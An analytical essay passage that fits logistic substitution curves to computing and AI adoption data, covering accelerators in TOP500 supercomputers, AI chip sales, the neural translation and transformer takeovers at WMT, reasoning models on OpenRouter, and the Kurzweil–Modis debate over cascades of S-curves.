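Accelerators are much further ahead by total performance. In November 2015, machines with accelerators supplied 143 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), just over a third of the list's total, according to R&D World's *Accelerator Use Surges in World's Top Supercomputers* (2015), which is also the source of Nvidia's growth figures. Ten years later, The Next Platform put their share at 86.2%.

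| | Share, Nov 2015 | Share, Nov 2025 | k per year | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | 21% | 51% | 0.14 | 32 years |
| Total performance | about 34% | 86% | 0.25 | 18 years |

The two measures give clearly different values of k. The average accelerated machine was about twice as fast as the average CPU-only machine in 2015 and six times as fast in 2025, and this growing lead accounts for the whole difference.

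The later performance figure slightly overstates the accelerators' share because it uses theoretical peak speed. El Capitan, which uses AMD accelerators, reaches 64% of its peak on the list's test, while Fugaku, which uses only CPUs, reaches 82%. If all CPU-only machines did as well as Fugaku, the accelerated share of measured performance in 2025 would be about 83%, and k would be 0.23.

Two readings are too few to fit a curve to the first half of the data and check it against the second, but the next list offers a small test. At a k of 0.25, the accelerated share should have reached 88% in June 2026. Instead, LineShine, a new Chinese machine without accelerators, took first place with 2.2 of the list's 18.7 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). If the rest of the list kept its earlier mix, the accelerated share fell to about 76%. In the full list by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026),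 accelerated machines provide 78% of the combined speed of the top 20, which supports that estimate.

One machine therefore lowered the logit by about 0.7, undoing nearly three years of progress at the earlier rate, although it changed the count of systems by only 1 in 500. Performance better measures where the calculations happen, but it is a poor measure for testing a model that assumes many separate decisions.

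### Is there a ceiling below 1?

Some buyers still have good reasons to choose CPUs alone. On the TOP500 list's standard high-precision test, LineShine does about 52 billion calculations per second per watt, not far behind El Capitan's 61 billion. It falls further behind on a test that allows less precise arithmetic, which is adequate for much of AI. TOP500 gives El Capitan 16.7 exaflops on that test and LineShine 7.9. Accelerators might therefore have a lower ceiling in scientific simulation than in AI.

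The counts don't yet show where that ceiling is. If accelerated machines level off at 76% of the list, their share of the newcomers in November 2025, a logistic curve through the June 2024 and November 2026 readings gives a share of 68% in November 2028. A curve through the same readings with a ceiling of 100% gives 73%. The difference is 25 machines, and the share has already deviated from a smooth curve by more than that.

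### Which accelerators do AI data centres use?

In AI data centres, the interesting competition is among accelerators. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips sold so far have the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, the best-known chips of the Hopper generation. The estimates cover only accelerators, so they can't be used to calculate the CPU's share.

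Nvidia's chip generations replace one another quickly. By January 2026, the B300, a Blackwell chip, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100, from the preceding Hopper generation, brought in less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Supercomputers change more slowly. In June 2026, 107 listed machines still used Hopper chips and 62 used Ampere, the generation before Hopper.

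The speed of the change from Hopper to Blackwell is weak evidence for a logistic takeover. Nvidia designs both generations, sets their prices and decides how many of each to order from its manufacturers, much as IBM controlled its mainframes. Customers who want Nvidia's chips have to buy whichever generation it is making. The same will be true of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so its first-year share may reflect factory output more than demand.

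Chips that the large cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, pose a more independent challenge. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs, so in-house chips are well past the experimental stage. But a large share at one date is compatible with either a takeover or stable coexistence, and only the trend in the logit of that share can show which is happening.

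That trend will be hard to measure. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so in-house chips have to grow that fast to keep their share. If they grew threefold a year while the rest grew 2.5-fold, k would be ln(3/2.5), or 0.18, and a takeover would last 24 years. A 20% error in the estimated number of in-house chips would also move the logit by 0.18, as much as a year of growth at those rates. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Trainium, so errors of that size are a concern.

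Over the next few years, in-house chips seem more likely to coexist with Nvidia's than to replace them. Google and Amazon both design chips and buy Nvidia's, and they can use their own for internal work while renting Nvidia's to customers whose software depends on them. The in-house share would then depend mostly on how much those two companies spend and how they divide their work, and it could rise for years before stopping well short of 100%. Large purchases of Google's TPUs by outside customers would be better evidence of a takeover than another record year of TPU use inside Google.

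### Supply, export controls and a few large buyers

Logistic curves are usually explained by buyers learning from one another. Buyers of AI chips may instead have already decided to buy and be waiting for delivery. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes the record-low number of new supercomputers to AI companies, whose purchases have made memory and other components scarce. The total speed of the 500 machines grew by only 4.4% in six months. The shortage slowed the spread of accelerators on the list even though demand for them was at a record high.

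A shortage can affect two rival chips differently. Suppose Nvidia has reserved most of the available high-speed memory for next year. A competitor's cheaper, better chip might then gain no share until its maker gets more memory. If a new memory factory opened the year after, the competitor's share would jump.

American export controls split the market by country by restricting which chips Nvidia can sell in China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip ownership counts Chinese purchases partly from models made for that market, such as the H20 and H800. A change in the rules can remove a chip from sale within days, even if customers still want it. Reed and colleagues argue that the controls also strengthened China's determination to develop its own processors. LineShine's home-grown CPUs fit that account, so the machine's success may not reflect a general preference for CPUs over GPUs.

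Purchases are also very concentrated. Five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14% each on average. If new purchases are divided the same way and one of these companies moves half of its orders from Nvidia to its own chip, the in-house share of sales rises by seven points. A rise from 20% to 27% adds 0.39 to the logit, about as much as a year of growth at a k of 0.4.

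The same thing happens among supercomputers. AMD's accelerators were in 12% of accelerated systems in June 2026, but The Next Platform credits them with 38% of accelerated performance in November 2025. Two machines at American government laboratories, El Capitan and Frontier, account for about two thirds of that 38%. If those two contracts had gone to another supplier, AMD would have had a small share by either measure.

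### Photonic, neuromorphic and quantum hardware

Several less conventional kinds of hardware might one day compete with today's accelerators. Photonic chips calculate with light, neuromorphic chips imitate the way neurons exchange brief pulses, and quantum computers use quantum states to solve certain problems with far fewer steps. None of them has a measurable share of AI computing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating sales covers only conventional electronic chips, designed by Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Huawei, Nvidia and Google.

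Estimating k requires a series of shares. If photonic chips did 0.01% of AI computing today, they would reach half in 9 years at a k of 1 and in 37 years at a k of 0.25, and no data exist for choosing between those rates. Both estimates also assume that the start-up period is already over.

The ceiling on quantum computers' share of all AI computing is just as uncertain. A quantum computer needs an ordinary computer to prepare its problems and process its results, and it is faster only for particular kinds of calculation. It may turn out to be another co-processor, in which case its share could stay small even if everyone with a suitable problem uses one.

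## Do new AI methods displace old ones along logistic curves?

AI methods aren't sold by the unit, so estimates of a method's share have to use other measures, such as research papers, competition entries, released models or the amount of text that models process. By these measures, some new methods have replaced old ones within two or three years, faster than most hardware takeovers. It is much less clear whether they followed a logistic curve. In machine translation, which has the best data, the new method's share seems to have risen rapidly and then stopped rising before it reached 100%. For computer vision and several other famous cases, the usual accounts give the winners but not the number of people who used each method.

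### What to count

Papers are the easiest thing to count, but the counts can mislead badly. Expert systems, the leading AI method of the 1980s, applied IF–THEN rules that programmers had collected from human specialists. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, counted papers about them at AAAI, a large academic AI conference. In 1983, AAAI had 19 papers in a category called Expert Systems, but only six had "expert" in their titles. In 1984, two of the category's six papers did. Searching titles for "expert" would have missed about two thirds of these papers, even while the method was fashionable.

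The problem gets worse once a method becomes routine. Expert systems disappeared from AAAI titles in the 1990s, and many people came to see them as a failure. But Senator points out that Oracle and other database vendors had built rule processing into their products. People who write rules for these databases are using the technique without calling it an expert system.

The number of AAAI paper titles that mention large language models (neural networks trained on huge amounts of text) rose from 1 in 2022 to 2 in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. These counts can't be converted into shares or logits without the total number of papers each year. Their growth slowed, from 36-fold in 2024 to less than fourfold in 2025. Unless the number of other papers fell drastically, the logit also grew more slowly, much as it would under the power-law growth that Jin and colleagues found in most scientific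 fields.

Competition entries are better because the organisers know how many there were and usually how each one worked. But a system that serves millions of people counts the same as a student project, and teams sometimes enter an old system just for comparison.

Counts of released models have a similar weakness. OpenRouter passes requests from developers and other users to hundreds of AI models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed its records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models read and write. Developers kept releasing small open models at a steady pace while those models' share of open-model use fell, so a count of releases would have missed the decline.

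Token counts come closest to measuring use, but they give long requests more weight than short ones, and each service's data cover only its own traffic. Aubakirova and colleagues note that people often run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter can't count them. Total use of small models may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell.

### From rules to statistics

Early researchers in language processing took a symbolic approach: they tried to write down the rules of language for machines to follow. The statistical approach instead estimates patterns from many examples. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that rule-based methods dominated machine translation until the end of the 1980s. The first statistical models appeared in 1990, and an improved version from 2003 soon became dominant.

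Those dates suggest a slow takeover, with more than ten years between the first statistical models and the version that came to dominate. But without shares for each year, we can't tell whether the path was logistic. The boundary between symbolic and statistical methods is also blurry. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the field, mentions that machine-learning programs can produce IF–THEN rules from data, so an analyst could reasonably count such a program as either.

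Expert systems do have a yearly series. In 1989 AAAI started a companion conference for AI applications already in use, and Senator gives the number of papers and the number with "expert" or "knowledge" in the title (expert systems are a kind of "knowledge-based system"). The last two columns below assume that no title contained both words.

| Year | Papers | "Expert" | "Knowledge" | Combined share | Logit |
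|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 | 45% | −0.18 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 | 57% | +0.29 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 | 42% | −0.32 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 | 69% | +0.79 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 | 31% | −0.79 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 | 24% | −1.18 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 | 28% | −0.96 |

A straight line describes the eight logits poorly. The line through all eight falls by 0.13 a year, which would mean a takeover time of 34 years, but a line fitted to only the first five years rises by 0.22 a year. That second line predicts a share of 76% in 1996, when the actual share was 28%.

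Much of this is noise, because in a year with 16 papers a single title shifts the share by six percentage points. The choice of words matters too. "Expert" fell from eight titles in 1991 to one in 1992, then rose to five, while "knowledge" rose from four to seven, then fell to six. Some authors may have preferred "knowledge" in 1992. The series shows that the vocabulary of expert systems lost ground after 1993, but it is too noisy to test the shape of the decline.

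### From hand-designed features to deep networks

Until the 2010s, most image-recognition programs used a learning algorithm to sort images by features that people had chosen to measure, such as edges or textures. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a medical scan, which someone first had to translate into features such as "inflammation" or "large spots on the liver". A deep network instead learns useful features from the raw images.

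This change is usually dated to 2012, when a deep network won ImageNet, a yearly competition in labelling photographs. That date marks a jump in performance, but testing the Fisher–Pry model requires the fraction of ImageNet entries that used deep networks each year, counted consistently. A list of winners doesn't provide that fraction. If nearly everyone switched within two or three contests, there would be too few data points for a test even if the counts were perfect.

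### Neural translation, worked through

Machine translation has data closer to the right kind because of WMT, a yearly evaluation in which research groups translate the same news stories and people judge the results. In 2015 the leading method was phrase-based statistical translation, which splits a sentence into short phrases, uses existing translations to estimate how likely each rendering is, and looks for the best combination. Neural translation uses one large neural network to turn the whole source sentence into the target sentence, as the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) explains.

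WMT had only one neural system in 2015, according to *Urdu-English Machine Transliteration using Neural Networks* (2020), which takes the figure from an earlier work. *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2018) counts 33 neural systems, three phrase-based and two rule-based, so the neural share that year was 87% and its logit was 1.89.

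The calculation also needs the total number of systems in 2015. A total of 20 would put the neural share at 5% and its logit at −2.94, and a total of 40 would put them at 2.5% and −3.66. The logit therefore rose by 4.8 to 5.6 over the next three years. That gives a k of 1.6 to 1.9 a year and a takeover time of 2.4 to 2.7 years, so doubling the assumed total makes little difference.

| Evaluation | What is known about neural systems | Share on the line, if 20 systems in 2015 | Share on the line, if 40 |
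|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | One system | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2016 | Best in 8 of the 9 translation directions they entered | 21% | 14% |
| 2017 | All or nearly all systems | 57% | 51% |
| 2018 | 33 of 38 systems | 87% | 87% |

The line has to pass through its two end points, so only the years between them test the fit, and 2017 seems to fit poorly. *Urdu-English Machine Transliteration using Neural Networks* puts the neural share that year at 100%. That figure is probably slightly too high, since *The JHU Machine Translation Systems for WMT 2017* (Ding, Khayrallah and colleagues, 2017) describes a Johns Hopkins entry that still included phrase-based and syntax-based systems. (Syntax-based translation is a statistical method that also uses grammatical structure.) But even a share of 90% would be more than 30 percentage points above the line.

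The neural share was 90% in the 2017 evaluation. A forecaster extending the line from 2015 through that point, with k between 2.6 and 2.9, would have predicted a share of 99% for 2018. That would have left the old methods with less than one of that year's 38 systems, but they had five.

Some of the five were special cases. The University of Helsinki entered its 2016 statistical system, without retraining it, so that a test of Finnish grammar would include one of that type. Leaving it out raises the neural share to 89%. Another of the phrase-based systems came from a separate track for programs that learn without translated examples. So the apparent ceiling may have more to do with who enters a competition than with a preference for the old method.

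Bojar and colleagues also evaluated 39 sets of translations from five online services. These were the systems the public used, but the count by method excludes them because the organisers did not know how the services had built them.

Competition wins don't measure how widely a method is used, because one good team can win most of a competition while nearly everyone else still uses the old method. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018) reports that in 2016 neural systems beat phrase-based ones in eight of the nine translation directions where they were entered. Much of that success came from one university. In *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) had the best or joint best system in seven of the eight directions they entered, among systems trained only on the data that WMT provided.

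Neural translation did not have the steady advantage that the Fisher–Pry model assumes. Sennrich's *Neural Machine Translation* (2016) compares English-to-German systems on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Method | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Neural | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 |

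The neural system was 3.1 points behind the best statistical system in 2015 and 2.6 points ahead a year later. The 2015 neural system came from Montreal and the others from Edinburgh, so the comparison is not exact. Researchers had little reason to switch before 2016 and a strong one afterwards. That change would explain a sudden rise in share much better than a constant k does.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

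The first successful neural translators were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running memory of the earlier words. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate all the words to one another directly. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was tired", attention lets the network connect "it" with "chicken" no matter how many words lie between them. Transformers also process the words together, which suits GPUs.

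Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017. *NMT*, a later set of slides by Sennrich, lists it as one of several competitive designs that year. In the 2018 evaluation, 29 of the 33 neural systems (88%) used it, and four used a basic recurrent network.

With only one measured share, the rate depends on the share assumed for 2017. If transformers had 10% of neural systems at that year's evaluation, k was 4.2 and the takeover time was about one year. If they had 25%, k was 3.1 and the takeover time 1.4 years. Either way, most of the change happened between two yearly evaluations, so a straight line, a sudden jump or almost any other path would fit.

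Researchers could probably switch so fast because they had little else to change. Teams in 2018 still split rare words into pieces and created extra training data by translating target-language text into the source language, as Edinburgh had done with recurrent networks in 2016. Public software such as OpenNMT could train either kind of network. EPROM buyers in the 1980s similarly had little else to change.

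### Old methods inside new systems

Some of the 2018 entries mixed several methods. Stahlberg, de Gispert and Byrne (2018), in *The University of Cambridge’s Machine Translation Systems for WMT18*, combined transformers, a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a phrase-based statistical system. The combination gave small but consistent gains over transformers alone. Bojar and colleagues thought that the transformer probably dominated the output and that the statistical system also had some influence.

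At least three other entries mixed neural translation with older methods. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and Japan's NICT institute combined it with statistical systems, and the company PROMT used a neural network to correct the output of its rule-based program. If Bojar and colleagues counted all four mixed entries among their 33 neural systems, the share of purely neural systems would be 76% instead of 87%. The logit would fall from 1.89 to 1.17, a difference equal to about five months of progress at the measured rate.

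Mixed systems can also make a gradual change look sudden. Neural networks first entered translation as components of statistical systems, according to *Neural Machine Translation*, and by 2018 a few neural systems had statistical components. If a team relies slightly more on the neural component each year, a count that assigns every system to one method shows no change until the year the system is reclassified.

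Other methods may now be partly replacing the transformer in the same way. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space layers and linear attention avoid this growth. A state-space layer carries forward a compressed memory of the earlier text, much as a recurrent network does, while linear attention rearranges the calculation so that the amount of computation grows only in proportion to length. Some language models released in 2025 and 2026 use one of these in most of their layers and ordinary attention in the rest.

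The new method's share of a hybrid model depends on what is counted. A model with 48 layers might use linear attention in 36 and ordinary attention in 12, which gives linear attention 75% of the layers. On a text so long that an ordinary layer needs ten times as much calculation as a linear one, linear attention accounts for only 23% of the calculation. A count of models might list this model under either method or under a third category for hybrids.

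A third heading for hybrids would at least show whether they are a transitional stage or a stable arrangement. If developers keep a quarter of the layers as ordinary attention year after year, the two methods are complements, and the Fisher–Pry model doesn't apply to them. A falling fraction of ordinary attention layers across successive models would be better evidence of a takeover than a rising number of hybrids.

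### Reasoning models

The most recent large change is the spread of reasoning models. Developers start from a base model, a language model trained to predict the next token in a large collection of text. For an ordinary chat model, they train the base model further to follow instructions and answer directly. For a reasoning model, they rely largely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and rewards for correct answers make the approaches that led to them more likely. The model learns to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

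OpenAI released the full version of o1, the first widely adopted reasoning model, in December 2024. Aubakirova and colleagues found that reasoning models handled a negligible fraction of OpenRouter's tokens early in 2025 and more than half by November. If "negligible" means 1% in February, k was 6.1 and the takeover time was under nine months. If it means 5%, k was 3.9 and the takeover time was 13 months. Both curves reach at least 98% by November 2026.

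Those rates are five to eight times the rate at which CMOS replaced NMOS in EPROMs. But they are calculated from only the start and end points, so they don't show the path between them. The forecast for November 2026 is a better test than the rise itself, because a share that had levelled off at 80% would clearly contradict it.

Part of the rise may come from a change in what people use OpenRouter for. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens to more than 50% during 2025. If reasoning models had handled 80% of programming tokens and 20% of all other tokens throughout the year, their overall share would have risen from 27% to 50% without anyone switching models for any task. This shift in use can't explain the whole rise, since reasoning models' actual share started near zero, but it would inflate k.

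Token counts also overstate the share of requests that go to models that write more. Reasoning models may generate orders of magnitude more tokens than direct-answer models on the same test, according to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of 151 test runs. The distortion depends on the length of the request. If a direct-answer model writes 200 tokens and a reasoning model writes 2,000 in reply to a 200-token question, reasoning models with half of the tokens have only 15% of the requests. If the request includes 6,000 tokens of code, they have 44%. The average request on OpenRouter had more than 6,000 tokens of input by late 2025, so the distortion there is probably modest.

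OpenRouter counts every token that passes through a reasoning model, even if the model does little reasoning. As developers build reasoning into their main models, customers who simply upgrade count as adopters. The measured share could therefore get very close to 100% while the share of requests that need long reasoning stays far lower.

Consumers adopted reasoning models much more slowly than OpenRouter's developers. Fast Company (2025) reported that only about 1% of people with free ChatGPT accounts used a reasoning model before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 came with a router, a program that decides for each request whether to use a reasoning model. Within days of the launch, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (quoted in Willison, 2025), the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% on free accounts and from 7% to 24%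 on Plus, a paid plan.

For Plus users, the logit rose by 1.43. At the rate of the shift to neural translation, that rise would have taken nine or ten months. OpenAI later reversed part of the change, ending automatic switching on 11 December 2025 for free accounts and for Go, its cheaper paid plan, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). OpenAI said these users preferred ordinary chat, though The Decoder also points to the cost of running reasoning models. Free and Go users could still select a reasoning model by hand, but few had done so before the router existed.

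Reasoning models also build on the older method instead of displacing it. One model tested in *Oops, Wait* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-32B, is an Alibaba Qwen model further trained on reasoning produced by DeepSeek's R1. In August 2025 Alibaba released a small Qwen model in two versions, one for direct answers and one for reasoning. Customers who switch between such versions still depend on the same training on text. Reasoning models can therefore replace direct-answer models, but their success increases the use of base models.

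Direct-answer models may also have a lasting advantage on some tasks. *The Reasoning Tax* found that the extra tokens improve accuracy more on tasks that require a chain of inferences than on tasks that mostly require recall. Someone who wants a short translation or a product category for each of a million items has little reason to pay for reasoning. If that kind of work makes up 20% of requests, the share that actually use reasoning can reach only about 80%.

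### When a provider retires a model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can end the model's use on a date it chooses. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it abruptly removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT, which then had 700 million weekly users. Many users were angry. Willison quotes one who had relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and roleplay, and who felt that GPT-5 was different enough to interfere with that work.

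GPT-4o's share fell because one company removed the option to use it, not because 700 million people compared it with GPT-5 and gradually changed their minds. The resulting share of zero does not show how many people would have stayed. It also has no logit, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Announcing a closing date in advance produces a slightly different path. If a provider tells software developers six months ahead that a model will close, some will move early and others will wait until the last week. The model's share then falls faster as the date approaches and drops to zero when the model closes. A logistic curve fitted to the first five months would miss that drop and predict a long tail of remaining users.

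Analysts can handle this by marking retirement dates and fitting the periods before and after them separately. They can also track the share of a method instead of a model version, since a single retirement affects it less. On OpenRouter, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 took the lead among reasoning models from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro within a few weeks, while the share of reasoning models as a group kept rising. But a retirement can still shift the method's share if a large provider withdraws its last direct-answer model, because customers who stay with that provider then have to use a reasoning model.

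People who have downloaded an open model's weights can keep using it after its developer stops supporting it, because the developer can't delete their copies. Open models should therefore have longer tails of use than closed ones, though that use is harder to measure.

### Can research activity predict a takeover?

Research often starts long before widespread use, so it might give early warning of a substitution. In *Identifying the mode and impact of technological substitutions*, Marr, McMahon and colleagues (2019) tried to identify two kinds of substitution from patent data. In a *reactive* substitution, the new technology first appears after the old one's performance has stalled, while in a *presumptive* substitution it appears when the old one is still improving.

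Marr and colleagues used published histories to label 20 past substitutions as one kind or the other. They looked for patterns in patents over time that distinguished the two kinds, and fitted a statistical model to the best combination of patterns. The model reproduced the labels well and passed checks on cases left out of the fit. It also showed some promise when given only part of the patent record.

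The model is useful, but it predicts only the kind of takeover and doesn't estimate k or the date when the new technology will reach half of the market. All 20 substitutions succeeded commercially, because Marr and colleagues left out technologies that never reached a mass market. They acknowledge that predicting success would require including them. Patent counts may also be less reliable for AI, since researchers often publish new methods as papers and free software.

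Whether a takeover is labeled reactive or presumptive can depend on how an analyst groups the methods. In Edinburgh's scores, phrase-based translation gained only 1.2 points in three years and looks nearly stalled, which would make the neural takeover reactive. But syntax-based translation gained 2.7 points over the same period, so an analyst who groups both as statistical translation would see an old method that was still improving when neural translation arrived, and would call the takeover presumptive.

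Recurrent networks were still improving when the transformer appeared. *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) reports gains of 2.2 to 5 BLEU points over that year's baseline systems, and first or joint first place in 11 of 12 directions among systems trained on WMT's data. Adner and Kapoor found that an old chipmaking tool with room to improve could delay its successor's adoption for years, but recurrent networks lost most of their share of WMT entries within about a year. Improvement in the old method seems to delay replacement much less when switching means changing a program instead of re-equipping a factory.

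Research doesn't always come before use. AAAI had only two titles about large language models in 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, and 72 in 2024, so public use came before most of the papers. Companies were slower. At AAAI's conference for applications already in use, titles first mentioned language models in 2025, when they accounted for four of the nine papers on deployed systems. The jump in AAAI titles would therefore have alerted a forecaster too late for consumer use, but about a year before these business applications appeared.

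## Does a series of S-curves add up to steady progress?

Between 2015 and 2018, machine translation moved from statistical systems to recurrent networks and then to transformers. If AI keeps changing methods like this, its performance might keep rising even though each method eventually stops improving. Substitution alone doesn't guarantee that, because a new method can replace the old one across a whole field whether it is 5% better or ten times better.

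In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technology as a whole has advanced at least exponentially for as long as it has existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) summarises his view as a "cascade of S-curves", in which each technology follows an S-curve to a plateau and its successor starts from there on a steeper curve.

Kurzweil's main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He counts it as the fifth paradigm to give computing exponential growth, after earlier ones that included relays and vacuum tubes. Engineers made vacuum tubes smaller until they could shrink them no further, and other devices then continued the trend. He expects that whenever one paradigm breaks down, several others will be competing to replace it, though nobody can say in advance which will win.

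### The arithmetic of successive waves

Suppose that each paradigm's ceiling is ten times the last one's and that a new paradigm arrives every 5 years. Performance then doubles about every 18 months. With waves D years apart, and each ceiling R times the last,

doubling time = D × ln 2 / ln R

If tenfold waves arrive every 8 years instead of every 5, performance doubles every 29 months. If they still arrive every 5 years but each raises the ceiling only fivefold, it doubles every 26 months. Over 20 years, tenfold waves multiply performance by 10,000 if they come every 5 years and by about 320 if they come every 8.

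A series of S-curves may add up to growth that looks steady. In one example, the curves are 5 years apart and each has a ceiling ten times the previous one. If each curve takes 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, their sum stays within about 8% of a smooth exponential. If each takes only 1.5 years, performance rises in steps, by 11% in two years and then more than sevenfold in the next two. So a smooth record is compatible with a series of S-curves, but it doesn't show that another will follow.

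In the table, a wave with a ceiling of 10 reaches its midpoint in year 0, and one with a ceiling of 100 does so in year 5. Each takes about three years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The columns differ only in when a third wave, with a ceiling of 1,000, reaches its midpoint.

| Year | Third wave in year 10 | Third wave in year 13 | No third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 61 | 60 | 60 |
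| 6 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| 8 | 156 | 109 | 109 |
| 10 | 610 | 121 | 110 |
| 13 | 1,099 | 610 | 110 |

The columns agree to within 3% up to year 6. A forecaster who fitted these two waves in year 6 would expect a plateau at 110, which is right only if no third wave comes. More accurate measurements of the first two waves would not help, because those waves contain almost no information about the third.

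### Modis's envelope

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, accepts the cascade but argues that it must end. In his view, the small S-curves are parts of a larger S-curve that also levels off. He cites the stable elements, which chemists discovered in four phases over three centuries, and Italian railways, which spread in three waves. The steps within such a curve get bigger and last longer until its middle, then get smaller and shorter.

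Modis uses this pattern to estimate how much growth remains. In his table, the envelope is 69% complete when life cycles have shrunk to 70% of the longest one, and 80% complete when they have shrunk to 41%. He applied this to Microsoft Windows, where XP had the longest life, Vista's was 57% as long, and Windows 7's would be 53% as long if Windows 8 came out in 2012. He concluded that Windows had completed between 69% and 80% of its growth and would reach its end by the late 2020s.

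But Kurzweil also expects cycles to get shorter, because each of his S-curves is steeper than the last. Shorter cycles are therefore consistent with both acceleration and exhaustion. The size of each step could distinguish the two, but release dates don't measure it. The gain per step shrinks in the second half of Modis's envelope and keeps growing in Kurzweil's cascade.

Modis also argues that an exponential trend has limited room to grow by the time it begins to matter. An exponential exceeds the matching S-curve by f/(1−f), where f is the fraction of the ceiling reached. At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which he considers large enough to notice. He also holds that nothing can seriously affect society before it reaches about a tenth of its final size. In his three examples (American oil, transistors per chip and world population), the trend seemed to take off at 7 to 13% of the ceiling,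 so at most a 14-fold increase remained.

The formula is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the rule about a tenth, which is based on those three cases and a comparison with the vulnerability of tree seedlings. If computing were at 0.1% of its ceiling, the gap between the two curves would be 0.1%, too small to detect in real data, and computing could still grow a thousandfold.

Modis's population curves show how much the projected ceiling depends on the period an analyst chooses. A fit to 1900–2009 levels off below 10 billion people. A fit to the past 2,000 years has a ceiling of 1,750 billion, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way. Modis regards the year 2700, when that curve would level off, as too remote for serious forecasting. Still, he allows that other waves of growth could follow the twentieth-century one, and the fit to the twentieth century can't show whether they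 will.

One of his forecasts for computing has since failed. In 2005 he concluded that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put it at about 92% and still rising. (Modis did expect another wave of growth eventually, mainly in poorer countries, after about a decade of slow growth.)

According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil maintains that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. I think that is nearly right, and it makes the dispute hard to settle. Modis is surely correct that no physical quantity can grow forever, but his argument doesn't give a date for the leveling off. To estimate one from Kurzweil's paradigms, an analyst would have to fit an envelope with three unknowns to five waves.

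### Six waves of chip density

Intel's chips provide a better record, at least within the latest of those five paradigms. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) collected data on Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. Most accounts of Moore's law count transistors per chip, but the chips also grew, doubling in area every 8.3 years. Burg and Ausubel therefore used the density, in transistors per square millimetre, of each year's densest chip.

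They compared three descriptions of the data using a version of the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. An exponential whose doubling time changes once, from 17 months to 33, scored −26. Two successive S-curves scored −40, and six scored −46. The exponential also underestimated every density since 1999.

In the six-wave version, density rises about tenfold in roughly six years and then hardly changes for at least three years. The table applies the doubling-time formula to the fitted waves.

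| Midpoint of wave | Years since previous midpoint | Ceiling relative to previous wave | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | – | – | – |
| 1972 | 6 | 19 times | 17 months |
| 1980 | 8 | 8 times | 32 months |
| 1991 | 11 | 11 times | 38 months |
| 1999 | 8 | 22 times | 22 months |
| 2008 | 9 | 13 times | 29 months |

(The last row uses the middle of the confidence interval for the sixth ceiling. The printed estimate lies far outside its own interval and looks like a misprint.)

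Density rose steadily over the 42 years as a whole, doubling about every 27 months, but much less steadily over any one interval. Extending the 1966–1972 pace to 2008 would have overestimated density by a factor of nearly 2,000. A single S-curve fitted during any of the first five plateaus would have predicted the end of progress, but the next wave raised density at least eightfold each time.

The flat stretches are probably less distinct than the six-wave version suggests. Burg and Ausubel found their waves with an algorithm that looked for steep rises followed by at least four nearly level years, and that favoured level stretches where there was a choice. The six-wave version also fits 18 parameters to at most 55 yearly readings. AIC penalises the extra parameters, but it doesn't correct for a search that was designed to find plateaus.

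Burg and Ausubel also fitted an envelope curve to the midpoints of the six waves. It levels off after one or possibly two more waves, as Modis would expect. They call this a "speculative leap", which seems fair because the curve is fitted to only six points.

### From takeovers to Moore's law

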